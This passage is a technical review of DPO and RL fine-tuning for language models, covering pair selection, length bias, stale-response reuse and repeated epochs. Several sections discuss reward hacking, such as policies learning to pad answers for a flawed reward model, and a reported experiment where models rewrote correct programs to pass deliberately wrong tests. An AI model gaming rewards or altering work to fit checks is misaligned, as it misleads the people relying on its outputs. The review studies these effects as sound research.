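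However, the DPO loss uses only the order of the reward model's scores, so a pair scored 9 and 1 enters the loss in the same way as a pair scored 6 and 5. The argument therefore works only if pairs with a large gap are also easy for the policy to tell apart. The low training loss suggests that they are. Training lasted one epoch, so the policy had not seen most pairs before their loss was recorded, and the low loss is a sign that the pairs are easy rather than memorised.

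Overly easy pairs are therefore the best explanation for the results. If the lowest-scoring of 400 responses is broken or off topic, the policy can distinguish it from the chosen response using features unrelated to answer quality. But when the two responses were nearly equal in quality, the training loss hardly fell. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) notes more generally that a score can be good at selecting answers and still produce poor DPO pairs, because DPO uses only the two responses in each pair.

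Xiao and colleagues settle on a rule that uses the lowest-scoring of 5 samples as the rejected response and the highest-scoring of all $n$ as the chosen one. They treat the lowest of five as an approximation of $\mu - 2\sigma$, but if scores are normally distributed, it averages only 1.16 standard deviations below the mean. Judging by their table, this difference should matter little. With this rule, all four models improved as $n$ rose from 5 to 200, except that Llama 3 8B Instruct got slightly worse after $n = 100$. The gains also appeared with a second reward model.

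The gain is smaller against a stronger baseline. The new rule gave Llama 3 8B Instruct a length-controlled win rate of 49.1% with 400 samples, but Meng and colleagues had already published 48.2% for DPO with the usual rule and 5 samples. With 80 times as many samples, the new rule's result was higher by only 0.9 points in length-controlled win rate and 2.7 points in raw win rate.

### How much the chosen response matters

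In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) reached an apparently opposite conclusion, that the chosen response matters most and the rejected one relatively little. They ranked five responses to each prompt from best to worst with a 27-billion-parameter reward model, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model on different pairs. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval after training on UltraFeedback prompts, averaged over three seeds. The model scored 12.7% before DPO.

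| Quality of the response that varies | Chosen varies, rejected is always the worst | Rejected varies, chosen is always the best |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | | 36.5 |
| Low | 25.8 | 34.5 |
| Medium | 26.7 | 34.2 |
| High | 30.9 | 33.6 |
| Best | 36.5 | |

Improving the chosen response raised the win rate by almost 11 points, while changing the rejected one changed it by about 3. A larger reward gap between the two usually comes with a better chosen response, so Pan and colleagues also varied the gap while keeping the chosen responses the same. Widening the gap from 1.9 to 3.5 reward points raised the win rate by 1.4 points, and widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 raised the win rate by 0.8. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap about the same raised the win rate by 7 to 9 points.

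The two studies mostly agree where their ranges of rejected responses overlap. The worst of five responses is much less extreme than the lowest of 400, so Pan and colleagues never tested the pairs that performed badly in Xiao and colleagues' experiments. The 400-sample results also hardly depended on the rejected response when it fell between $\mu - 2\sigma$ and the mean.

A formula from Pan and colleagues helps to explain both findings. If the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

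$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Suppose a reference model writes good and mediocre answers equally often, and very occasionally a broken one. Of the chosen responses, 80% are good and 20% are mediocre, and we set $\beta = 1$ to keep the numbers small. If 80% of the rejected responses are mediocre and 20% are good, the ratio of chosen to rejected frequency is 4 for good answers and 0.25 for mediocre ones, so the trained policy writes good answers 94% of the time. If instead nearly all the rejected responses are broken, and the few others are good or mediocre equally often, the ratio for good answers is only four times the ratio for mediocre ones. The policy then writes good answers 80% of the time, which is their share of the chosen responses, so the broken responses add nothing to what the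 policy would learn from the chosen responses alone.

A model can learn a lot from chosen responses alone when they come from other models. Pan and colleagues got 35.8% from supervised fine-tuning on the best responses, compared with 36.5% from DPO with the worst response as the rejected one. Much of the gain from improving the chosen response may therefore come from imitation. Xiao and colleagues sampled both responses from the policy, which leaves less to imitate and perhaps makes the rejected response matter more.

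*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) reimplemented Direct Nash Optimization, an iterative form of DPO that adds an answer from a stronger model to the policy's own samples. Varying the number of samples from 1 to 7 changed the length-controlled win rate by at most 2.1 points, and varying the minimum rating gap changed it by at most 2.4. Removing the stronger model's answers, or making either of two other changes to the data, lowered it by 6 to 10 points. The source of good chosen responses seems to matter more than a few extra samples. But each result comes from a single run, GPT-4o both wrote the stronger answers and judged the final models, and seven samples are too few to test for the decline seen at 60 or more.

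Rejected responses did matter in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, by Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026). They trained Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on programming problems. The chosen solutions were always the same verified answers from GPT-4o, and every rejected solution failed at least one test. The 14-billion-parameter model's share of correct solutions rose from 59.7% to 63.3% as they gradually replaced its own rejected solutions with ones from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Using random text of the same length as the rejected solutions helped little more than further fine-tuning on the chosen solutions, which fits the easy-pair explanation.

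To see what made a rejected solution useful, Cai and colleagues sampled eight from one source and compared those the reference model was likely to produce with those it was unlikely to produce. The two groups passed the same fraction of tests and differed in length by at most 32 tokens. Training with the unlikely ones gave better results, 63.1% against 61.9% in the clearest case. A reward score can't capture this difference, since the solutions were equally wrong. The most useful rejected responses seem to be recognisable attempts at the task that the policy is unlikely to write.

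However, taking rejected responses from a smaller model can make length a shortcut again. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports that when Qwen3 4B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones, the chosen response was longer in 82% of pairs, with a median difference of 510 characters.

Developers disagree on how to handle such length differences. For LLM-jp-4, they dropped any pair in which one final answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. Like other caps on the difference in length, this rule still allows the chosen answer to be the longer one in most pairs. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) deliberately built a length bias into its pairs by requiring the chosen answer to be longer. It also told the model to be extremely detailed when writing two of the four candidates.

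### How length grows over several rounds

Developers often repeat the procedure, sampling new responses from the trained policy and running DPO again. A bias in the scores can build up over successive rounds. If one round makes the policy's answers longer, the next round starts from longer samples, and the longest may again get the highest scores.

*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu et al., 2024) measured this bias in DICE, a method that needs no separate reward model. DICE samples 16 responses, scores them by the implicit reward of the model's latest DPO run, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and uses the highest- and lowest-scoring responses as the next pair. The score measures how much the last round raised a response's probability, so if that round taught the policy to write more, longer responses will tend to score higher in the next one.

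The chosen responses in the first round were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Chen and colleagues therefore subtracted a length penalty before ranking the responses:

$$r_{\mathrm{LR}}(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \alpha |y|,$$

where $|y|$ is the length in characters. They searched for the $\alpha$ that brought the average length difference closest to zero. At $\alpha = 0.023$ the difference was −21 characters. R-DPO has a similar term in its loss, but there a developer has to train a model to test each $\alpha$. In DICE, changing $\alpha$ only means ranking the same responses again.

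The table shows AlpacaEval results after one round on Zephyr 7B, a chat model based on Mistral 7B, using only pairs that the model generated.

| Length penalty | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this round | 12.7 | 10.7 | |
| None | 13.3 | 15.4 | 2,570 |
| $\alpha = 0.023$ | 18.9 | 19.3 | 2,109 |
| $\alpha = 0.046$ | 14.4 | 9.1 | 876 |

Without the penalty, the raw win rate rose by almost 5 points, but the gain nearly vanished after correcting for length. With the penalty, the raw and length-corrected win rates both rose by 6 to 9 points. Doubling the penalty made answers less than half as long and removed most of the improvement.

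An average length difference of zero is a weaker condition than length balancing. If the chosen response were 500 characters longer on half the prompts and 500 shorter on the other half, the average would be zero, but length could still predict the winner for each kind of prompt. The answers here were still quite long after the correction, but shorter and better than without it.

Both rounds mixed in some of the original preference data. After the second, the length-controlled win rate reached 20.7% for Zephyr and 27.6% for a Llama 3 8B model that had started at 18.2%. Chen and colleagues chose $\beta$ by its results on AlpacaEval, so these scores are probably inflated, but the Llama model also improved on Arena-Hard, from 22.3 to 39.1. In the second round, the Llama model's raw win rate rose by 5.2 points and its length-controlled win rate by 2.5, so some of the later gain may again have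 come from length. Chen and colleagues saw no continued improvement beyond three rounds.

Newer iterative methods have the same problem. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that answers from several of them grew to between 2,400 and 3,300 tokens by the third round, while their length-controlled win rates stopped improving. Its proposed method scores responses along several dimensions and rescales each one so that a dimension correlated with length can't dominate the total. The method's answers stayed near 1,600 tokens, and it had the highest length-controlled win rate in the comparison.

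Length may not be the only problem in later rounds. In *TPMM-DPO* (2026), the length-controlled win rate of ordinary iterative DPO fell from 28.7% in the second round to 23.4% in the third. That score adjusts for longer answers, so the drop suggests that the answers got worse in other ways. Using an average of the earlier models as the reference, instead of only the latest one, raised the third-round score to 31.6%, and learning how much weight to give each earlier model raised it to 38.8%.

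## Training on responses from an earlier policy

Iterative DPO samples new responses from the policy for every round, and PPO and GRPO do so for every batch. Sampling is slow because a language model generates one token at a time, yet developers usually discard the responses after one or a few updates. Using each response for more updates would save a lot of computing time, but the policy would then train on responses that it has become more or less likely to generate since they were sampled.

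A developer can reuse responses by making several updates on one fresh batch before sampling the next. A developer can also train the policy on responses that a much earlier version wrote, perhaps using each only once. The second practice occurs when some machines keep generating responses while others train, or when someone replays the archive of a finished run. The two practices overlap, since a batch's responses are seven updates old by the eighth update on it, but experiments have given different results for them. Both differ from making several passes over a fixed set of preference pairs, where the developer never samples new responses.

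### The importance ratio

Suppose an earlier policy answered a prompt with response A 20% of the time and response B 80% of the time. The current policy writes A 40% of the time and B 60%. An archive of 100 responses from the earlier policy contains about 20 copies of A and 80 of B, whereas fresh sampling would give 40 and 60. To correct for this, developers weight each stored response by the importance ratio

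$$r(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the current policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the one that wrote the response. The probability of A has doubled, so its ratio is 2, and the ratio of B is 0.75. The 20 copies of A then count as 40 and the 80 copies of B count as 60, as they would in a fresh batch.

The correction is right on average but can be very noisy. If a response's probability has risen from 1 in 1,000 under the earlier policy to 1 in 10 under the current one, an archive of 100 responses from the earlier policy probably doesn't contain it, but any copy it does contain counts 100 times. The further the policy has moved, the more the update depends on a few rare, heavily weighted samples.

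### What clipping does

PPO multiplies the ratio by the response's advantage $A$, which is positive if the response scored better than expected and negative if it scored worse. It then limits the result:

$$\ell(r, A) = \min\big(rA,\; \mathrm{clip}(r,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big).$$

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the allowed range with the nearest limit. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a common choice, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2. PPO updates the policy to increase $\ell$, so a response affects the update only while $\ell$ still changes with the ratio.

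| Advantage | Ratio | $rA$ | Clipped version | PPO uses | Effect on the response's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | pushes it up |
| +1 | 2 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | none |
| −1 | 2 | −2 | −1.2 | −2 | pushes it down |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | none |

Clipping removes PPO's incentive to push a response's probability further in the intended direction once it has already moved far enough, but PPO can still correct a change in the wrong direction. For example, if a response has doubled in probability, PPO stops raising it if the response is good but can still lower it if the response is bad.

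Clipping only loosely limits how far the policy can change. On the first update after sampling, every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect. Updates on other responses can also push a ratio past the limit. With language models, developers usually clip each token separately. If every token in a 200-token response becomes 0.35% more likely, the probability of the whole response roughly doubles, but each token's ratio is still far below the limit of 1.2.

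Clipping also can't correct a wrong reward. The ratio depends only on how likely the text is, while the advantage sets the direction of the update. If the reward model overrates a padded answer, the advantage is positive and PPO makes the answer more likely. Clipping drops the answer from the update once the ratio reaches 1.2, but the next batch comes from the updated policy, so the ratio starts again from 1. Four batches that each reached this limit would roughly double the answer's probability, and forty would multiply it by almost 1,500. Even perfect importance weights would, on average, only give the same update as fresh responses with the same wrong scores.

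### Several updates on one batch

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds of reuse on tasks where the true reward was a simple function of response length. In one task, Min Length, the best response was the shortest possible one. They trained a reward model on preference pairs that followed this rule, optimised the policy against the reward model, and measured the true reward from the responses' lengths.

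Tajwar and colleagues found that PPO shortened responses about as well with eight passes over each batch as with one. They also tried an online form of best-of-$n$, which trains the policy to imitate its highest-scoring responses. Two passes worked better than one, but many more made the results worse. They suggest that imitation keeps pulling the policy back towards the older version that wrote the responses, which limits exploration. PPO avoids this because clipping drops responses whose probability has already changed a lot.

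The experiments with reward-weighted regression, which imitates every response but gives more weight to those with higher rewards, varied the number of passes only on a toy problem with ten-token sequences. More passes generally slowed learning there, but not consistently. Learning was faster with five passes than with two, and with ten than with seven.

A method that doesn't keep the policy near its earlier version can fail with only four passes over each batch. *Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026) trained a tiny transformer to copy a sequence in reverse, with a reward only if the whole output was correct. One method it compared, from *Delightful Policy Gradients* (Osband, 2026), adjusts the size of each update according to how surprising the response was, but uses no importance ratio and sets no limit on how far the policy moves. Averaged over 20 seeds, this method ended at 2.0%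 error with one pass per batch and 48.3% with four. Four passes also did worse on seven of eight easier variants, though by much less. One of the largest increases in error on these variants was from 0.07% to 4.56%.

GRPO has both clipping and a KL penalty, but its error still varied erratically with the number of passes. On a similar task, its final error was 4.3% with one pass, 37.6% with two, 6.3% with four, 3.3% with eight and 1.1% with sixteen, so more passes did not consistently make it worse. These are averages over 30 seeds, so the high error at two passes is unlikely to come from one unlucky run. Clipping alone did not keep training stable. On sequences of seven tokens, removing GRPO's KL penalty while keeping the clipping raised the error from 14.5% to 66.6%. The penalty in these runs measured the distance from the policy that had just generated the batch, not from a fixed reference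 model, so it directly limited how far repeated updates could move the policy.

Kaddour's own method, target policy optimisation (TPO), decides before the first update how far the policy should move. For a group of sampled responses it sets target probabilities

$$q_i \propto p_i^{\mathrm{old}} \exp(u_i),$$

where $p_i^{\mathrm{old}}$ is the response's share of the group's probability when it was sampled and $u_i$ is its score, measured in standard deviations from the group's average. If two responses are equally likely and score +1 and −1, the target for the better one is 88%. Each pass brings the policy closer to 88%, and then the updates stop. An ordinary policy gradient would go on pushing the better response up with every pass.

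TPO's final error stayed below 2.3% for every number of passes from one to sixteen. Extra passes mostly made TPO learn faster. At one point in training, the error was 0.2% with four passes and 1.1% with one, but both runs ended below 0.1%. Kaddour varied the number of passes only on these miniature tasks. TPO and GRPO ended with similar accuracy on grade-school mathematics, with models of 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters.

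### Responses that are several updates old

To test staleness separately, Tajwar and colleagues used 64 responses in every update but varied how many they sampled at once, from 64 to 256. When they sampled 256, they updated the policy four times before sampling again, so the last update used responses that were three updates old. They used each response only once.

Even this short delay slowed PPO on Min Length and left the responses longer. It made almost no difference on Mode Length, where the best response had the dataset's average length and the reference model already wrote responses close to it. A third task also rewarded short responses, but most of its preference data consisted of very short responses that the reference model rarely wrote. Fresh responses had an even larger advantage in the training score on this task. Using old responses seems to do the most harm when the policy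 has to change a lot, because they contain few examples of what it needs to learn. Tajwar and colleagues expect ordinary preference training to resemble Min Length in this respect, since labellers tend to favour responses much longer than those the reference model usually writes. In a more realistic test with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, delay also lowered the gold score for reward-weighted regression and for REINFORCE, a simple policy gradient method without clipping.

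Oddly, a three-update delay did harm while eight passes over the same batch did not, even though the responses were older by the eighth pass. Tajwar and colleagues credit PPO's clipping for the good result with eight passes, but the runs with stale responses used the same clipping, so it can't be the whole explanation.

Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous RLHF*, studied delay with a learned reward and a separate gold reward model, on the task of summarising Reddit posts. They sampled enough responses for $N$ updates and made all $N$ before sampling again. They compared the runs by win rate and by how far each policy had moved from its starting point. PPO's win rate was highest at $N = 1$ and fell as $N$ grew. Online DPO, which applies the DPO loss to pairs that the policy has recently written and the reward model has ranked, was the loss most robust to delay. Larger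 policies were also more robust to delay. A larger reward model reduced overoptimisation but didn't make the policy more robust to old data.

Training on responses from a slightly earlier policy can save time. In one asynchronous system, some processors generate the next batch of responses while others train on the previous one. This system trained an 8-billion-parameter chat model about 40% faster than the ordinary procedure, which alternates between generation and training, and reached the same final performance.

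Longer delays can make training collapse. In *GAC*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on mathematics problems, using responses generated a fixed number of updates earlier. Training without a delay was stable. Reward and accuracy both collapsed around step 220 with a delay of 8 updates, around step 150 with 16, and around step 130 with 32. None of these runs recovered. GRPO uses the same clipping rule as PPO, and it did not prevent the collapses.

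The gradients changed before the scores did. Xu and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of successive updates, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Without a delay, the similarity stayed near zero. With a delay of 8, it spiked around step 180, about 40 steps before the reward fell, and with a delay of 16 it was already rising at step 80. Their explanation is that stale responses don't yet reflect the most recent updates, so training repeats the same correction and overshoots.

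Gradient alignment control (GAC) shrinks the part of each gradient that points in the same direction as the previous one, and skips the update if the two are nearly parallel. The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks. The third column of scores is for the better of two earlier methods that adjust the clipping or the permitted distance between the policies.

| Model | GRPO, no delay | GRPO, delay of 16 | Better earlier method, delay of 16 | GAC, delay of 16 |
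|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.9 | 21.4 | 22.8 | 24.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.9 | 32.9 | 34.1 | 38.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.4 | 47.0 | 49.7 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.8 | 48.0 | 49.8 | 53.7 |

GAC recovered nearly all the accuracy lost to the delay, while the earlier methods recovered only part of it. This supports the overshooting explanation. But the comparison doesn't include a lower learning rate, which would also weaken repeated steps, so part of GAC's advantage may come simply from taking smaller steps.

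Delay doesn't always limit what a model can eventually learn. Kaddour cites a 2025 study of large-scale training by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, in which delay changed how efficiently training used computing power but not where performance levelled off. They recommend capping importance ratios. The point at which delay becomes harmful probably depends on the correction, the learning rate and the task, so the collapse at 8 updates doesn't establish a general threshold.

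### Replaying a finished run

In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics for 1,000 steps with MaxRL, a relative of GRPO that gives more weight to problems the policy rarely solves. They saved every batch of responses, then went back to the original base model and repeated the updates on those batches in the same order.

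If every calculation were exactly reproducible, this would recreate the original run. In practice, tiny numerical differences make the new model drift from the one that generated the responses. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose at first, then fell to nearly zero by step 100. With importance ratios capped at 2, the replay followed the original run until about step 600, then dropped sharply and only partly recovered.

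Sheng and colleagues trace the drift to the baseline that policy gradient methods subtract from the reward. Let $\pi_t$ be the policy that wrote a batch, $p$ its success rate on a problem, and $\hat\pi$ the model in the replay. A correct answer has a reward of 1 and an incorrect one a reward of 0, so after subtracting the baseline $p$, the updates push correct answers up and incorrect ones down. On average, this is the same as increasing

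$$w\,p\,\Big[-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_t^{+}\,\|\,\hat\pi\big) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_t\,\|\,\hat\pi\big)\Big],$$

where $\pi_t^{+}$ is the distribution of the old policy's correct answers and $w$ is a weight that depends on the algorithm. The first term pulls the model towards the correct answers. The second pushes it away from the policy that wrote the batch. While the two policies are identical, the second term has no effect. Once they differ, it widens the gap, and a wider gap strengthens the push.

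Suppose, for example, that the old policy gave a certain wrong answer 30% of the time and the replayed model gives it 1% of the time. A hundred fresh responses would contain that answer about once, but a hundred archived responses contain it about 30 times, and each copy pushes its probability down at full strength. The correct importance ratio would weight each copy by 1/30. Sheng and colleagues applied their ratios to each token separately, with a cap, so their correction was approximate.

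The successful method was to train the base model to imitate all the saved responses, right or wrong, without using the rewards. The researchers made one update per batch, in the original order. This maximum-likelihood training reduces $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_t \,\|\, \hat\pi)$, which the baseline increases, so any drift corrects itself. The imitating model followed the original run's whole learning curve, with an average gap of between 0.2 and 1.1 percentage points on four benchmarks.

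The order of the batches strongly affected accuracy. Replaying them backwards raised accuracy on MATH-500 from about 57% to 70% in the first 100 updates, but it then fell back to 57% as the model reached the earliest batches. A model that imitates ends up about as good as the last policy it imitated. Training on the final batch alone, with 4,096 responses out of roughly four million, brought the base model within one point of the finished one on three benchmarks. A smaller model trained on grade-school problems needed the last 50 batches to get that close.

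This fits the earlier result with best-of-$n$, where imitation also pulled the model towards the policy that generated the responses. That pull is a problem when training a policy to improve on its own earlier version, but a replay needs it. A replay of this kind can therefore avoid the need to repeat a run, but it won't do much better than the original.

### Unstable training and reward hacking

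The collapses in these 2026 studies all happened on tasks where a program can check the answer. Reward and accuracy fell together, whereas under reward hacking the reward would have kept rising. These results show that old responses can make training unstable, but they aren't evidence that old responses make a policy more likely to exploit a learned reward model.

Training on responses from an earlier policy could increase or reduce reward hacking. Repeated updates on one batch let the policy learn the same scoring errors more thoroughly. But if the policy has just started producing a new kind of padding that scores well, older batches contain few examples of it, so training on them might slow the exploitation. On Min Length, where Tajwar and colleagues could compare the learned reward with the true one, fresher responses led to a higher true reward. This is reassuring for fresh sampling,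 though a reward that depends only on length leaves much less room for hacking than a reward model for chat.

Imitating an earlier policy's saved responses isn't a safeguard against reward hacking either. If that policy had learned to pad its answers, its last batches would be full of padded answers, and a model trained to imitate them would presumably learn to pad too, even if its own training used no reward. Sheng and colleagues used only tasks with automatic checks and did not test this.

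### Recorded conversations with fresh answers

*COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of the instability by reusing only the context. It trains a model to write programs over several turns. After each attempt, the system runs the program on some public tests and shows the model one that failed. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the current policy must repeat this whole exchange for every new batch.

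COBALT records the exchanges once, using a reference model that makes 16 attempts at each problem, with up to three turns per attempt. The researchers keep exchanges that contain at least one correct program, discard problems that are too easy, and cut each exchange at every turn. The policy then reads a recorded beginning and writes the next program. GRPO trains the policy with a reward based on the share of hidden tests that the program passes. This step needs no correction for old responses, because the policy writes the program being rewarded and only the earlier attempts in the prompt come from the reference model.

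This leaves a smaller mismatch between training and testing, because at test time the model has to continue from its own attempts rather than recorded ones. Chen and colleagues prove that if every policy stays within a KL divergence of $\eta$ from the reference model, training on recorded contexts reduces performance by at most an amount proportional to $T\sqrt{\eta}$, where $T$ is the number of turns. Rewarding each program without regard to later turns makes sense if the model can usually repair a bad attempt in one step. This approach suits programming better than tasks where an early mistake can't be undone.

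COBALT raised the share of problems solved on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, from 32.3% to 38.5% for Qwen3 8B and from 22.7% to 31.7% for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The recordings came from fine-tuned versions of these models but worked just as well for training the originals. With four attempts per problem, Qwen3 8B solved 34.9%, compared with 30.5% and 33.1% in published results for two methods that generate whole exchanges during training. Chen and colleagues warn that those methods used different training data. They estimate that COBALT training takes less time per example on half as many processors, but the estimate excludes the computation needed to make the recordings.

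A further experiment tested the effect of wrong test feedback. For each of 184 problems, the expected outputs of two public tests were swapped, so that no correct program could pass both. A model that has written a correct program may then see a failed test and break the program to pass it. All six models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved fewer problems after seeing the feedback than on their first attempt.

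Training had made this worse. The table shows how many times each model changed its program to fit the incorrect tests, as counted by GPT-5.

| Training | DeepSeek 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 61 | 229 |
| Fine-tuning and COBALT | 196 | 855 |
| Fine-tuning and COBALT with perturbed data | 119 | 85 |

Some of the increase may reflect better programming, because a model that writes more correct programs has more of them to break. But the Qwen3 8B model fine-tuned with COBALT did lose accuracy, from 47.0% of these problems solved on its first attempt to 41.4% after eight more turns. It had learned to rely on feedback because the feedback in its training data was always right. Reusing recorded exchanges may not be the cause, since a model trained on fresh exchanges with correct tests could learn the same habit. The experiment didn't include the same base models trained on fresh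 exchanges.

Because the exchanges were already on file, the researchers could address the problem without generating any new text. They reran the recorded programs on tests with swapped outputs and added the resulting false feedback to the training contexts. The reward still came from correct hidden tests, so the policy scored well only if it ignored the false feedback. Qwen3 8B then improved over the turns, from 47.7% to 50.5%. Its score on LiveCodeBench fell slightly, perhaps because the model had also become more reluctant to accept correct feedback on hard problems.

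This is a different problem from a policy that exploits its training reward, because the hidden tests were correct and the misleading signal was in the prompt. Still, it shows that recorded data has the advantage of letting developers add the situations they are worried about before training starts.

### Matching samples and updates

When a method that reuses data beats one that doesn't, the cause may be the extra updates rather than the old data. *Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization* (Montenegro, Venturelli and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in experiments on simulated robots, not language models. Ordinary PPO collects a batch, makes several passes over it and throws it away. The paper's two variants also keep the batches from a window of recent iterations. The experiments use different ways of matching the methods on the number of updates and the amount of new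 data.

Suppose PPO samples 1,000 responses per iteration and makes four passes over them in groups of 100, which gives 40 updates. If a developer keeps the responses from the last four iterations and still makes four passes, each iteration has 160 updates.

| Run | New responses | Responses in the window | Passes | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4 | 40 |
| Reuse, same number of passes | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4 | 160 |
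| Reuse, same number of updates | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1 | 40 |
| Ordinary PPO, more passes | 1,000 | 1,000 | 16 | 160 |

If the second run beats the first, the reason could be either the older responses or the additional PPO updates. Comparing the first run with the third, and the second with the fourth, keeps the numbers of new responses and updates equal within each pair. A developer who mainly wants to reduce sampling could add a fifth run with 250 new responses per iteration and a window of four batches. With four passes, this run would also make 40 updates, and it would show how much performance is lost by sampling a quarter as many responses.

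Montenegro and colleagues also prove lower bounds on how much each update improves the policy. The bounds include a penalty that depends on the earlier policies in the window, and no update can reduce it. They therefore recommend keeping those policies close to one another. One of the two variants uses a steadier importance ratio, which divides the current policy's probability by the average probability over all the policies in the window. Suppose the current policy makes a choice 10% of the time, and the four policies in the window made it 0.1%, 5%, 8% and 10% of the time. If the oldest policy made that choice, the ordinary ratio is 100, while the averaged ratio is about 1.7. The averaged ratio cannot exceed 4 as long as the current policy is one of the four.

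In the staleness test by Tajwar and colleagues, every update used 64 responses and no response was used twice, so only the age of the data changed. The delays in Xu and colleagues' runs also changed only the age, so both are fair tests of staleness. The effect of changing the number of passes is harder to interpret. In Kaddour's experiment, four passes meant four times as many updates on the same number of samples, so the error of 48.3% may have come partly from too many large steps. A run with four passes and a quarter of the learning rate would help to separate this cause from the reuse of data.

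The meaning of Tajwar and colleagues' result with eight passes depends on how they compared the runs. If they compared them after equal numbers of updates, as the axis of their plot suggests, PPO did as well with an eighth of the samples. If they compared them after equal numbers of samples, PPO made eight times as many updates for no benefit.

With a learned reward, a developer also has to track how far each policy has moved from the reference model. Two runs with the same number of samples and updates can end at different distances, and Gao and colleagues' gold-model curves show that true quality depends strongly on that distance. A test of whether old responses encourage reward hacking should therefore also compare the runs at equal KL divergence, and score them with a judge that was not used in training.

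## Repeated passes over a fixed preference dataset

A second epoch of DPO updates the model further but adds no new information about what people prefer. PPO and GRPO may also train several times on one batch, but they soon sample and score new responses. More passes over a fixed preference dataset don't correct wrong labels or add comparisons for kinds of answers the dataset doesn't cover. As training continues, the policy also moves away from the starting model, so the recorded pairs may resemble its own answers less and less.

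Researchers disagree about how much harm repeated passes do. In one large set of experiments, models started getting worse before finishing the first epoch, but one of the best-known open chat models of 2023 improved over three epochs.

### One label seen many times

Suppose 70% of labellers would prefer response A to response B, but the dataset contains only one judgement of the pair, in favour of A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the margin that matches the 70% rate is $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. The DPO loss on the recorded pair is $-\log \sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the policy's margin. This loss falls with every increase in $\Delta$, so each further pass over the pair pushes the margin up, even after it exceeds 0.85.

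DPO weights each update by $\sigma(-\Delta)$. In the table, each pass raises the margin $\Delta$ by exactly this amount, and no other pair affects the margin. The last column shows what the average loss would be if new labellers judged the same pair.

| Passes | Margin | Predicted preference for A | Loss on the recorded label | Loss on new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
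| 1 | 0.50 | 62% | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 71% | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 80% | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 91% | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 4.59 | 99% | 0.01 | 1.39 |

A second pass over the dataset still helps a little. By the tenth, the predictions are worse than an untrained model's, even though the training loss is lower than ever. The policy correctly ranks A above B throughout, but it becomes far too confident.

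If ten labellers had judged the pair and split seven to three, the opposing updates would have cancelled at a margin of 0.85. A real model also uses the same parameters to score every pair, so similar pairs with the opposite label can limit how far a margin grows. A large model can often fit each pair separately, which weakens this protection.

An excessive margin also means a very large change in the policy. With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy must multiply the odds of A over B by about 4,800 relative to the reference model to reach a margin of 0.85, and by almost seven billion to reach a margin of 2.26.

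### What the pairs leave open

The DPO loss depends only on how likely the policy is to write the chosen response relative to the rejected one, so a policy can lower the loss while mostly writing other responses. In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) give an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference model writes them 45%, 45% and 10% of the time, and the dataset contains a single comparison, in which the first response is preferred to the second.

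The loss on a recorded pair is lowest when the second response has zero probability, whatever the probability of the first. The worst response isn't in the pair, so a policy that writes it half the time has the same loss as one that always writes the best response. Another pass over the pair can't correct this, but fresh samples would soon include the worst response, and someone could mark it down.

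*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) tested this on a toy problem, training a small recurrent network on a single preference pair to choose one of three actions at each step. DPO and two related methods all moved substantial probability to sequences absent from the data. Repeated DPO runs gave noisy, differing results, as one would expect if many policies fit the pair equally well.

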